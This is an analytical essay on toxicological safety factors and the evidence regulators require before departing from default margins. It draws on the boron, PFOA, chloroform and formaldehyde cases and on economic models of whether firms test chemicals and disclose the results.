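Other experts drew different conclusions about boron. Zhao, Unrine and Dourson (1999) compared two WHO working groups that had interpreted the available data differently and reached total factors that differed more than twofold. In 2010 Japanese experts considered a chemical-specific factor for boron but kept the default, partly because the kinetic data came from non-Asian people. Boron is about as simple as chemicals get in this respect, since the body doesn't break it down, and most others leave more room for disagreement.

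### When data raise the margin

PFOA and PFOS are persistent industrial chemicals, once commonly used to make non-stick and stain-resistant products. People eliminate them far more slowly than laboratory animals do, so the same daily dose builds up to a much higher level in human blood. The 2017 review used EPA's 2016 models of this buildup to calculate kinetic species factors of 189 for PFOA and 196 for PFOS, in place of the usual 4.0.

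With WHO's other three defaults unchanged, those figures would give composites of about 4,700 and 4,900. The default of 100 would have set limits almost fifty times too high. Unusually resistant human tissue probably could not offset a difference that large.

In 2008 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) applied the default factor of 100 to PFOA and added a factor of 2 for uncertainty about how the body handles the chemical, which amounted to a kinetic species factor of 8. The following year, EPA used a much larger factor in a provisional assessment, based on how long PFOA stays in the body. A British advisory committee on toxicity reviewed both and preferred EFSA's value because it thought EPA's relied on "too many assumptions that cannot be supported robustly" by the data.

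EPA's later figure of 189 is more than twenty times EFSA's 8. The comparison is rough because the agencies started from different studies, but the extra factor of 2 looks much too small in hindsight. The British committee's caution about weak data was reasonable as a scientific standard, but it left a looser limit in place while the evidence improved, even though WHO had favoured the higher factor in its guidance for such cases.

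### How often regulators use the method

The working group behind the 2017 review searched the scientific literature from 2000 onwards to find out what had happened since WHO published its guidance. It also sent a request for examples, including failures, to about 60 institutions in the WHO network and about 70 government bodies, industry associations and others. Outside experts then discussed the collected material at a meeting in June 2016.

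The group found more than 100 actual or potential CSAFs. Regulators had developed 34 of them for their own assessments, and about half of those relied on physiologically based models. The rest included proposals by outside researchers and calculations not tied to a particular safety limit. Some entries overlapped because several organisations had studied the same chemical.

Nearly all the regulators' factors concerned differences between species. Excluding PFOA and PFOS, the kinetic factors the group could calculate from regulators' models ranged from 0.44 for chloroform to 4.2 for 2-butoxyethanol. Factors for tissue sensitivity ranged from the 0.1 mentioned above to 5 for the insecticide methomyl.

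Regulators had adopted few chemical-specific factors for differences among people, though researchers had published many. Besides boron, the group lists methylmercury, trichloroethylene and cadmium. For methylmercury, EFSA and JECFA used a kinetic factor of 6.4, which is the default multiplied by 2 to account for variation in how mercury levels in hair relate to those in blood. EPA modelled the relation between intake and blood levels and used 3. For cadmium, EFSA replaced the full tenfold factor for differences among people with 3.9, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median in a pooled analysis of human studies.

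The group found no regulator that had separately replaced the factor of 3.16 for differences in tissue sensitivity between people. WHO's rules allow data to replace it, but almost nobody has the data, so it has nearly become a minimum margin that no evidence can remove.

Only eight organisations, from six countries, formally answered the request for examples. Six reported failed attempts to develop or adopt a CSAF and mentioned no successes, but so few replies are weak evidence of how often attempts fail. The group also didn't count the assessments in which regulators used the default, so the 34 factors can't be expressed as a share of all assessments. It still sees "significant progress" in uptake. That may be fair compared with 2005, but 34 factors from many agencies over more than a decade is a small number.

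Default factors sometimes stay in place because regulators cannot check a proposed model or lack confidence in it. Health Canada kept the default tenfold species factor in a draft assessment of bromate in drinking water, mainly because there were no human data to check the model against. EPA at first rejected a model for the solvent N-methyl-2-pyrrolidone because it lacked confidence in the model. It adopted the model in 2015, after working with the developer to improve the model and its documentation. Standard toxicity tests add to the problem because they are not designed to show how a chemical causes harm, so a company can complete every required study and still have no data that would replace a default.

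EPA's 2014 guidance takes a broader approach. The agency uses the term "data-derived extrapolation factors" and accepts data on a whole class of chemicals as well as on the one under review. It also encourages assessors to look for relevant data before they use a default.

International panels had already done something similar for carbofuran and several other pesticides whose effects depend mainly on peak concentration. Data on 75 medicines showed that peak concentrations vary less than total exposure, so the panels replaced each of the two kinetic defaults with a factor of 2, without measuring peaks for the pesticides. This is sensible toxicology, and it spares animals and volunteers. But a manufacturer may then get a smaller margin without producing new data on its own chemical, which weakens the default as an incentive to test.

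### Whether the tens protect enough

According to Martin and colleagues, the common belief that the tenfold factors are worst cases is a myth. They read the history as showing that scientists meant the factors only to be adequate. They also argue that nobody can call a factor conservative without first saying how much risk is acceptable, and that nobody can check whether the resulting limits achieve that level of protection.

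The data support at least the narrow point that the tenfold factors are not worst cases. One of the six pesticides that Dourson and Stara cited was 100 times as toxic to people as to rats in single doses. PFOA and PFOS are stronger examples because they involve the long-term exposure that the factors are supposed to cover. Cases such as methomyl are weaker evidence. Its factor of 5 for tissue sensitivity is twice the default, but the full tenfold factor for species differences would still be enough if people had no more than twice the animals' internal exposure.

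In the 2017 review, most chemical-specific factors were lower than the defaults they replaced. The authors conclude that the defaults generally protect people, and they regard PFOA and PFOS as infrequent exceptions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the chemicals in the review are not a random sample. Companies have most reason to pay for data when they expect a smaller factor, and WHO observes that the amount of data often depends on a substance's economic importance. People may be unusually sensitive to some obscure chemical that nobody has studied.

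Another defence is that multiplying two cautious numbers gives a more cautious result than either alone. If each factor of ten is large enough for 95% of chemicals, and the two differences are independent and follow the same lognormal curve, the combined factor of 100 is large enough for about 99%, because few chemicals are extreme in both respects. If each factor of ten covers only 80%, the combined factor covers about 88%. Multiplying helps less if the same chemicals tend to be extreme in both respects. Nobody knows the true curves well enough to choose between these figures, and Martin and colleagues make a similar point about such calculations generally.

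The hundredfold factor may also have to cover problems that neither tenfold factor was meant for, such as effects that a weak animal study missed and exposure to many chemicals at once. Only the margin left after accounting for differences between species and among people can cover those problems.

Several organisations that answered the working group's request stressed that public health agencies need to be conservative, and associated the defaults with reassurance. The authors reply that agencies should have less confidence in defaults than in factors based on data, because defaults carry more uncertainty. They want regulators to use a well-supported CSAF whether it is above or below the default. This seems right for a chemical with good data, but it doesn't help with the many chemicals that have none, for which regulators must still decide how often they are willing to be wrong.

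The authors also think toxicologists can now often tell from a chemical's structure that species are likely to differ a lot, and can investigate further. If so, a regulator could refuse to apply the usual factor of 4.0 to such a chemical until someone had measured how fast people eliminate it. This rule would probably cover close relatives of PFOA, but could still miss a persistent chemical of an unfamiliar kind.

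## How strong the evidence must be to displace a default

In 2009 a British committee declined to use EPA's large factor for PFOA because it thought the evidence for it was too weak. The committee was in effect applying a departure standard, the test that evidence must pass before a regulator sets a default aside.

Two agencies that both divide by 100 when they have no data can still set very different limits if one requires stronger evidence to depart from that default. Suppose one agency immediately accepts the study of rats and volunteers and raises the additive's limit from 0.1 to 0.4 milligrams per kilogram a day, enough for the company to sell it. The other waits until a second laboratory has repeated the study and most toxicologists agree, which takes six years. During that time, the company can sell the additive only in the first agency's country.

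A strict standard delays the use of good studies, and a lenient one lets in bad studies. How strict a regulator should be depends partly on which mistake is worse. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that a less cautious alternative is correct. If she adopts it and it is wrong, the harm to health costs *H*. If she keeps the default and the alternative was right, the needless restriction costs *C*. She does better to depart when

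$$p > \frac{H}{H + C}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should depart once the alternative is more likely than not. If the harm to health is nine times as bad as the other mistake, she should wait until she is 90% sure of the alternative. Nobody can estimate *H* and *C* reliably for most chemicals, but any departure standard implies some ratio between them. A rule that always follows the more likely theory implies that they are equal.

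### The dispute of 1994

The 1994 National Academies committee argued about standards for departing from defaults mostly in connection with cancer. Under its main default for carcinogens, the linear default, EPA assumed that a substance that caused cancer at high doses also carried some risk at every lower dose, and that the risk fell in proportion to the dose. The main alternative is to assume a threshold, a dose below which the substance causes no cancer. A regulator who accepts a threshold can divide it by a safety margin, as with a food additive, and the resulting limit is often far looser than one based on the linear default.

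EPA's policy kept each default in force "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", almost the same words that JECFA had used for its factor of 100. The policy gave no guidance on how much evidence was needed or how good it had to be. The whole committee wanted EPA to clarify this, but its members could not agree on the test, so their report included two opposing appendices.

Adam Finkel wrote the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* on behalf of the members who wanted defaults to be both scientifically plausible and protective. He proposed that EPA's default be the most cautious model that scientists consider plausible as a general rule. EPA would depart from it only on "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", that the alternative is also at the cautious end of the plausible range.

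Under this test, scientists would have to agree that the linear model was no longer plausible for a chemical before EPA could replace the linear default with a threshold. Thinking a threshold more likely would not be enough. EPA could adopt a more cautious model more easily, as soon as scientists agreed that it was plausible. Finkel acknowledged this asymmetry, though he expected the need for consensus to keep such cases rare.

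He defended the asymmetry partly by appealing to what the public wants. A traveller who doesn't know whether the airport will have a 20-minute queue or none will allow for the queue, since missing the plane is worse than waiting. He also had a mathematical reason. Suppose the median estimate of a risk is *X*, with a standard error of a factor of ten in either direction. Under the usual lognormal distribution, the mean is 14*X* and the 90th percentile is 19*X*. A regulator who used a cautious estimate would therefore be much closer to the mean than one who used the median.

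Finkel's argument about research bears most directly on firms' incentives. He said some committee members thought the previous decade's research had been unbalanced. Models that would lower risk estimates, such as thresholds or cases where people are less sensitive than test animals, had attracted much more money and attention than possibilities that would raise them, such as chemicals reinforcing one another. He did not think this was necessarily sinister. But if most new research pushes estimates down, he thought EPA should start with high estimates and let the research lower them. If it started in the middle, it would be relying on somebody to fund the less popular research.

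Finkel gave no figures for the imbalance, although it fits the incentives of companies that want looser limits. A harder problem is that his remedy may discourage the research it relies on. Companies fund research into less cautious models because they hope regulators will use the results. If a consensus takes fifteen years to form, fewer companies will fund it.

Two other members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, made this objection in the reply, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted that EPA should choose cautious defaults, but they opposed using caution as the test for replacing a default. They called that test an "excessively high hurdle" for new science and predicted that it would discourage research and keep risk estimates at the level the defaults had set.

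Their best argument is that scientists can rarely show a model is implausible at doses below the range where they have observations. No practical animal experiment could detect a cancer risk of one in a million, so a linear model will usually remain plausible at low doses whatever researchers find at high ones. A company could therefore produce excellent evidence for a threshold and still fail Finkel's test.

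McClellan and North preferred to let scientists weigh the alternatives case by case, with outside review by EPA's Science Advisory Board. If the default and the alternative were both plausible, they thought EPA should give decision-makers both estimates. They thought Finkel's traveller would also want more than a single number, and would want to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes.

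A traveller with better information still has to decide when to leave, and an agency still has to publish one limit. A company considering a study wants to know what result would change that limit. McClellan and North agreed that EPA needed better criteria, but they didn't supply a test that a company could use to predict the outcome. Landowners facing vague approval standards under the Endangered Species Act had the same difficulty, and most did not apply.

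The two sides were closer on how EPA should report a risk when scientists are unsure which theory is right. Suppose scientists think there is an 80% chance that a chemical has a threshold and poses no risk at ordinary doses, and a 20% chance that it poses a risk of *X*. The committee agreed that EPA should not report only the average, 0.2*X*, which neither theory predicts. Finkel would keep *X* as the estimate until scientists agreed that it was implausible. McClellan and North would tell the decision-maker both possibilities and their odds.

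### Whether caution stifles research

In his National Academies appendix, Finkel called it a legitimate concern that conservatism can stifle research if EPA seems uninterested in evidence that it has overstated a risk. He also admitted that requiring consensus tends to slow the adoption of less cautious models in their early stages. But he thought researchers could still submit good data that EPA could fit into its *existing* model, whether the data raised or lowered the risk estimate. For instance, a company could measure how much of a chemical reaches the tissue without challenging the linear default. On this reading, the demanding test applies to replacing a theory, and EPA can accept better measurements more easily.

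Finkel had made a stronger concession in 1989, writing in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* that certain kinds of conservatism can be a "powerful disincentive" for needed research. If an agency has announced that it will use only the animal test that gives the highest estimate of cancer risk, a company that pays for another test can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, which Finkel called a "stacked deck".

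In 1994 he defended the same kind of default on the grounds that it encouraged research. If EPA relies on the most sensitive of four groups of rodents, he argued, a company has a reason to find out which group resembles people. If EPA instead pooled all four results, a company could lower the estimate just by adding more routine tests to the pool.

The two arguments are compatible. A cautious default can make another rat study worthless while making it valuable to learn why rats get tumours. Research into the cause is worthwhile only if EPA will accept its findings, so the default's effect on research depends at least as much on how much evidence EPA requires to depart from it as on how cautious it is.

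Research on kidney tumours in male rats shows roughly what kind of evidence would pass Finkel's test. Some chemicals cause these tumours through a protein that is arguably unique to male rats, which suggests that the tumours are irrelevant to people. EPA accepted this, and Finkel thought the evidence would probably have passed his test, though a later critic questioned whether it supported a different estimate of the risk. So evidence could pass the test, at least when researchers could explain why an animal result did not apply to people. It is harder to show that a risk disappears at low doses.

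James Wilson thought neither side was entirely right. He argued that hard defaults suit decisions an agency makes repeatedly, such as approvals of food additives. An analyst should depart from such a default only when highly confident that the alternative serves the policy's aims at least as well. For other decisions, he preferred assumptions that analysts adjust according to the reliability of new evidence, without a set standard for departure.

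Wilson's approach and a hard default give different limits when the evidence is middling. Suppose the standard factor for differences in how rats and people handle the additive is 4, and a small study puts it at 1. Under Wilson's approach, an analyst who trusts the two equally might use their geometric mean, 2, which would raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.2. Under a hard default, the limit would stay at 0.1 until the evidence passed the test, then jump to 0.4. Wilson's approach therefore lets a company gain a higher limit from partial evidence, but also from a weak study, unless the analyst is good at judging reliability.

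### A default kept against the agency's own evidence

In its 1996 draft cancer guidelines, EPA proposed a test for departing from the linear default. EPA would drop the default when adequate data on how a chemical causes cancer showed that linearity was "not the most reasonable working judgment" and provided sufficient evidence for a nonlinear alternative. This test was much easier to meet than Finkel's, because EPA could drop the linear model while it was still plausible.

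The draft was soon applied to chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine and causes tumours in rodents. US law requires EPA to set a health goal for such contaminants at a level with no known or expected harm and an adequate margin of safety. A separate, enforceable limit also reflects what is practical. In 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because, under the linear default, no amount was entirely safe.

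An expert panel convened under EPA's auspices later concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose range. The evidence suggested that high doses kill cells, and that tumours arise as the body replaces them. In March 1998 EPA agreed. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion based on cancer risk alone, using a thousandfold margin below the safe dose implied by the animal studies. Because chloroform can damage the liver at lower doses, EPA proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion.

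In December 1998, however, EPA issued a final goal of zero. It said the science behind the nonlinear approach was "well founded" but that it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy. Two industry associations sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000). The drinking-water law required EPA to use the best available, peer-reviewed science, and the judges found that EPA had openly overridden that science.

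The court rejected each of EPA's defences. EPA argued that a goal above zero would set a precedent, but the court replied that only the result was new, because EPA would be applying its existing rules to new evidence. EPA also wanted to wait for its advisers, but the court said that evidence can always change later, and that "available" cannot mean "expected to be available at some future date". The court also rejected EPA's defence that the decision was "interim".

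EPA's most scientific defence was that it was reconsidering how much of people's total chloroform exposure comes from drinking water. If the share was 20% rather than 80%, the goal would fall to 70 parts per billion. The court accepted that this might justify choosing 70 from a range of 70 to 300, but not choosing zero, which was outside the range. This approach to doubt about a replacement value seems sensible, since the regulator can choose the cautious end of the new range without returning to a default that its own evidence contradicts.

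EPA also argued that the zero goal had no practical effect. But it had set clean-up targets for chloroform as low as 6 parts per billion, assuming that any dose carries some risk of cancer, and the court thought a zero goal would probably raise the industry's clean-up costs. The proposed goal of 300 parts per billion was fifty times the lowest of those targets, a bigger change than most of the chemical-specific factors in the 2017 review would produce.

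On the day of the hearing, in February 2000, EPA released a draft report in which its advisers also found a nonlinear approach scientifically reasonable. EPA then stopped defending its decision, and after the ruling it removed the zero goal from its regulations.

The case gives only limited support for letting evidence displace a default. The industry did not challenge the linear default itself, and EPA had already said publicly that the evidence on chloroform was good. A company would have had a much harder case if EPA had never reached a conclusion. The ruling also depended on one statute's requirement to use the best available science. Under a law without that requirement, a court may be more patient with an agency that wants a wider consensus first.

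According to *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience*, Health Canada used a physiologically based model to assess chloroform in 2001 under the country's environmental protection law. The model's result was equivalent to a factor of 0.44 for species differences in toxicokinetics, instead of the usual 4. But in 2006, when Health Canada set a drinking-water limit for the family of chemicals that includes chloroform, it went back to 4. With everything else unchanged, using the model would have allowed a limit about nine times as high.

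Health Canada gave two reasons for not using the model. The first was that there was still uncertainty about how these chemicals in drinking water affect people's health. The department was using chloroform to represent the whole family, so a model of chloroform alone might not have resolved that uncertainty. The second was that using the model would have meant "a considerable raising" of the limit, and Health Canada saw a need for conservatism. This is a policy reason that better data on chloroform cannot address, so companies have no reason to pay for such data. Health Canada may have been right to want a low limit for something that nearly everyone drinks, but it could have set one by using the model and adding an explicit policy margin. Companies could then have seen which part of the total their data could change.

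### EPA stops asking when to depart

The chloroform case encouraged critics of defaults. Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001), in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*, complained that EPA still treated defaults as long-held policy. They wanted EPA to use defaults only where it had no relevant data, and to show how much each one changed the estimated risk. Their complaint partly reflects an industry view. Barnard and Morgan practised at a Washington law firm, and McClellan, who had co-written the 1994 reply, was a former president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology.

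EPA moved some way towards them in its final cancer guidelines. EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) describes an approach that "begins with a critical analysis of available information" and turns to defaults only if that information is missing, limited or of insufficient quality.

Commenters asked EPA for specific criteria for leaving a default. In its *Summary Response to Public Comments*, EPA said it had often used defaults unless there was sufficient reason to move away from them. Because it now started from the data, it saw no need to answer the question directly. Some commenters wanted to keep defaults because they protect health, while others wanted EPA to avoid them as far as possible.

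EPA's answer is not very convincing, because assessors still have to decide when information is good enough to do without the default, which is the same decision in different words. Starting from the data may still change results, since assessors no longer have to justify leaving the default and may find it harder to reject a weak study. Under either approach, a company learns little about how strong its evidence must be.

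In 2009 another National Academies committee favoured a more explicit test, under which EPA would adopt an alternative only if it was clearly superior to the default. In the earlier example, scientists think a chemical has an 80% chance of having a threshold. Under Finkel's test EPA would keep the linear default, since a 20% chance is still plausible. Under the 1996 draft, EPA could probably drop it. Under the committee's test, an alternative four times as likely as the default might well count as clearly superior, but one with a 55% chance would not. By the formula for *p*, this test suits a regulator who thinks wrongly loosening a limit is a few times worse than wrongly keeping it. That seems a reasonable middle position, though assessors could still argue about what "clearly" means.

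### Formaldehyde from 1994 to 2026

McClellan and North's main example of research displacing a default was formaldehyde, a gas that manufacturers use in glues for wood products and many other goods. Researchers measured how often it binds DNA to proteins in the tissues where tumours might start, and so how much of the gas actually gets there. The National Academies reply reports how the upper bound on the cancer risk at one part per million fell as assessors added these data:

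| Data used for the dose | Upper bound on risk | Cancers per 10,000 people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None (default method) | 0.016 | 160 |
| Tissue measurements in rats | 0.0028 | 28 |
| Tissue measurements in rats, then monkeys | 0.00033 | 3.3 |

The rat data cut the estimate for formaldehyde almost sixfold, and the monkey data cut it more than eightfold again, for a total reduction of about 48-fold. McClellan and North described this as a large reduction in uncertainty, from a range of 0 to 0.016 to one of 0 to 0.00033. The range did narrow, but only because the data lowered its top. The data did not rule out zero, so they did not settle whether formaldehyde has a threshold.

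The example is good evidence that research can change an estimate enormously, but weaker evidence against Finkel's test. The measurements gave assessors a better figure for the dose reaching the tissue, which is roughly the kind of data Finkel thought EPA could use in an existing model. He might have accepted them without requiring a consensus that the default was implausible.

EPA's next major assessment was a 926-page review of inhaled formaldehyde, which its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) published in August 2024. IRIS assesses the toxicity of individual chemicals. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA’s Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk* describes the review as 35 years in the making. The review concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in people who inhale it, and that children are especially vulnerable to its effects on breathing. It also estimated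 the cancer risk at a given concentration in air and provided a safe level for other long-term effects.

EPA relied on both in its risk evaluation of formaldehyde, which it completed around the end of 2024 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. EPA found that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk to health.

After a change of administration, EPA released a draft on 3 December 2025 that would drop the IRIS cancer number and long-term safe level for formaldehyde (Zaleski, 2026, *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*). EPA would base its starting point for short-term inhalation on irritation of the eyes, nose and throat, and would still find an unreasonable risk. EPA said that two of its advisory committees had questioned whether the IRIS values met the law's requirements to use the best available science and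 to weigh the evidence as a whole. It also cited a May 2025 presidential order on "gold standard science".

According to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation Of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift In Regulatory Priorities*, the EPA's draft would allow workers higher exposures than the IRIS values would, and would no longer find an unreasonable risk in some uses that involve long-term, low-level exposure. The draft was still under consideration after the comment period closed on 2 February 2026.

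California and other states object that the draft leaves out exposures that are too weak to irritate anyone but could still cause disease over many years. A limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer only if formaldehyde does not cause cancer at lower levels. For chloroform, EPA had evidence that tumours follow from cell damage at high doses. That case is harder to make for formaldehyde because it can alter genes, and the linear default makes most sense for chemicals that act directly on DNA. The advisory committees' doubts about the IRIS numbers may be sound, but doubts about one estimate of the cancer risk are not evidence that the risk is absent at low doses.

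Under Finkel's test, EPA would have needed a scientific consensus before moving to the less cautious approach, and the states' objections suggest that it would have struggled to show one. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to use the weight of scientific evidence but does not define the phrase. In September 2025 EPA proposed to add the presidential order's definition to its regulations under the Act. If it does, the definition will also affect how assessors weigh studies of other chemicals, and companies will have to use it to judge what evidence EPA is likely to accept.

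## When a firm gains by testing

A company that can't be sure a regulator will accept its evidence still has to decide whether to pay for a study. The study might show that its chemical deserves a smaller margin than the default or a larger one, or it might settle nothing. If the company cares only about its average profit, it should run the study when

$$p \times a \times S - q \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance of a favourable result, *a* is the chance that the regulator then accepts it, and *S* is what the company saves from the smaller margin. The chance of an unfavourable result is *q*, the loss it brings is *L*, and the study costs *c*.

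Take some invented figures. The company has a 60% chance of a favourable result, which the regulator would accept half the time, and a smaller margin would save it $20 million. It has a 20% chance of an unfavourable result, which would cost it $10 million. The study costs $3 million. The average gain, in millions of dollars, is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 10 - 3 = 1$$

so the company tests. If the regulator becomes harder to persuade and *a* falls to 0.3, the same study loses $1.4 million on average and the company doesn't run it. The break-even point is an *a* of about 0.42.

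The $3 million price for testing is plausible. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) cites an estimate of $2 million to $4 million for testing whether one chemical causes cancer. The formula probably makes testing look a little too attractive, because it leaves out risk aversion. A small company might refuse to test if it had a one-in-five chance of losing $13 million, even if testing paid on average.

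### Larger defaults and stricter standards

With the other figures fixed, the company tests whenever *a* × *S* is above about $8.3 million. A larger default usually raises *S* because there is more margin to remove, while a stricter departure standard lowers *a*. The table gives the company's average gain in millions of dollars.

| Saving from a smaller margin | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.2 |
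|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 1.0 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| $30m | 4.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| $40m | 7.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

If a regulator enlarges the default so that the saving *S* rises from $20 million to $30 million, the company tests even when *a* is only 0.3. But a regulator who wants a larger default out of caution may also be more sceptical of evidence against it, which would lower *a*. If *a* falls to 0.2, even a doubled saving of $40 million is too small to justify testing. Finkel and his opponents could therefore both be right in the National Academies dispute of 1994, because his hope that cautious defaults would encourage research was about *S*, and their fear that evidence would face a high hurdle was about *a*.

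A larger default also makes more test results favorable to the company. Suppose a study finds that the same dose produces six times as much exposure in people as in rats. That result helps the company if the default is 10 but hurts it if the default is 4. If the default is set at the typical value, testing is about as likely to hurt the company as to help it.

A regulator can push *S* up only so far. The company can't save more than the product is worth to it, and a large enough default can bring *S* down to zero. In the earlier example, a good toxicokinetic study raised the additive's limit to 0.4 milligrams per kilogram a day, above the 0.2 that heavy consumers would take in. If the regulator adds an extra factor of 3 that such a study can't remove, the same good result gives a limit of only 0.13. The company then can't sell the additive as planned whatever the result, so it has no reason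 to run the study.

As McClellan and North pointed out, a regulator can also ask for evidence that no practical experiment could supply, which makes *a* zero. Wagner quotes a calculation that it would take three million dosed animals and three million undosed ones to show, with 95% confidence, that a cancer risk is below one in a million. If displacing a default requires such an experiment, the default is in practice a fixed margin.

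However, *Test Design*, an economic analysis of sellers who choose their own tests, finds that a higher certification standard can cut wasteful testing and make the market more efficient. Ideally, a regulator's *a* would be low for weak studies and high for good ones. A strict standard becomes a problem when it lowers *a* for good studies too.

### Whether companies may hide bad results

Suppose *a* is 0.3, so the company loses $1.4 million on average by testing. If it may keep a bad result to itself, *L* is zero:

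$$0.6 \times 0.3 \times 20 - 3 = 0.6$$

The company tests again, but the public record becomes biased. If 100 companies in this position each test a chemical, about 60 get good results, 20 get bad ones and 20 learn nothing useful. The 20 with bad results withhold them and keep selling under a margin they know is too small. The regulator therefore receives 60 favourable studies and no unfavourable ones, although a quarter of the conclusive results were bad.

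If the law made the companies report every result, none of the 100 would test. The same 20 chemicals would be on sale under the same margin, and nobody would know about the danger. So letting companies hide results may not make the public less safe than a reporting duty that stops them from testing, though it is clearly worse than having both the tests and the reports.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models sellers that can test their products for free, and concludes that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosing test results is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, because it could have tested at no cost. The best of the silent sellers then gain by disclosing, which makes the remaining ones look worse, until nearly every seller has tested and disclosed. If disclosure is mandatory,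 silence shows only that the seller hasn't tested, so it can skip testing without arousing suspicion.

Testing usually costs money, and then firms may test too much or too little. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. The following figures are invented, but they follow the model. Each unit of a product causes either $2 or $10 of harm, with equal probability, and the firm is not liable for any of it. Customers buy less when they expect more harm. If they expect harm of *h* dollars, the firm's profit in thousands of dollars is

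$$\frac{(20 - h)^2}{4}$$

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $81,000 if the harm is $2 and $25,000 if it is $10, for an average of $53,000. A firm that doesn't test earns $49,000, because customers assume the average harm of $6. Testing is therefore worth $4,000 to the firm.

If disclosure is voluntary instead and half of all firms test, those with bad results stay silent, so the silent group contains two untested firms for every one hiding a bad result. Customers can't tell them apart and expect harm of $7.33, which gives each silent firm about $40,100. A firm that tests earns $81,000 half the time and $40,100 otherwise, or about $60,600 on average. Testing is now worth about $20,400, five times as much as before, because a firm that tests can hide bad results and because customers' suspicion of silent firms lowers what an untested firm earns.

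Neither rule gives the right amount of testing here. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when demand falls in a straight line, as in this example, the information is worth twice as much to society as to a firm that must disclose it, so its value to society is $8,000. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm won't run a test that costs $6,000, though society would gain from it. A firm will run a $15,000 test under voluntary disclosure, though the information isn't worth that much even if everybody learns it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better overall, and they could not find a simple way to tell which one is.

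Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had been more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In that model, people investigate too much when they are free to stay silent, so sellers should have to disclose what they know. Buyers, however, may not look for useful information unless they can keep it to themselves. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this assumes sellers and buyers start out equally informed. In their example, a homeowner suspects there is water under the foundations. If she must disclose what a surveyor finds, she may choose not to hire one so that buyers will assume her house is ordinary.

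A company that already suspects a problem with a chemical can also expect to lose money by testing it. Suppose it sees a 20% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a bad one. Even if the regulator accepts good results half the time, testing loses the company $7 million on average. If it can hide a bad result, it still loses $1 million on average, so letting companies hide results does not get the most worrying chemicals tested.

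#### What silence costs under a default margin

In the economic models, a firm loses by staying silent only if customers grow suspicious, and real people may not be suspicious enough. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. A default margin avoids this weakness because the regulator sets the penalty for silence in advance, so the penalty doesn't depend on customers working out why the firm has said nothing.

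A regulator can also combine the margin with a duty to report every result. In the example, the duty raises the *a* × *S* the company needs from $5 million to $8.3 million. The regulator could make up for this by accepting good evidence more readily or, with *a* at 0.3, by using a default large enough to raise *S* to about $28 million. Either seems better than allowing companies to hide results, because the record stays complete. Enforcing the duty requires some way of finding out what companies know. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, since it can demand documents and compel testimony.

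Bigger penalties for concealment may encourage disclosure less than one would expect. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models sellers who owe damages if they hide what they know, and finds that they disclose less often as the damages rise. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. Regulators don't reward silence in that way, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

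### How liability law rewards ignorance

Wagner, a law professor, argues that American courts make *L* large and *S* small. People who sue over a toxic product must present research showing that it can cause their kind of illness. The manufacturer is usually the only party able to do that research. If it does none, it can generally avoid liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it tests and finds harm, it may give future plaintiffs the evidence they need.

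Careful testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose testing was state of the art when the harm was still undiscovered. But plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, and a testing programme that falls slightly short may give no protection, while plaintiffs can still use its bad results as evidence. If *S* is zero and the other figures are unchanged, testing loses the company $5 million on average. The loss would be far greater for a chemical like PFOA, where the data indicated a much larger margin.

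This is hard to reconcile with Polinsky and Shavell's result for strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. They find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure are equivalent under this rule, because customers know they will be compensated and don't need to know the risk. In 1997, Wagner had already objected that an earlier paper by Shavell wrongly assumed plaintiffs have other sources of information. She seems right about diseases such as cancer, which take decades to appear and have many causes. She accepts that her argument may not apply to injuries that appear at once, where plaintiffs can often prove the cause without the manufacturer's research.

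The evidence on testing fits Wagner's account. She relies on a 1984 National Research Council review, which estimated that about 80% of some 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce had no toxicity data. Companies had tested chemicals made in large volumes no more often than the rest. We would expect this if a good result saved them nothing, because larger sales would then give them no extra reason to test. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the courts. Testing costs money and customers rarely pay more for a tested product, so many chemicals would probably have gone untested even if there had been no lawsuits. Wagner says only that the legal rules are partly responsible.

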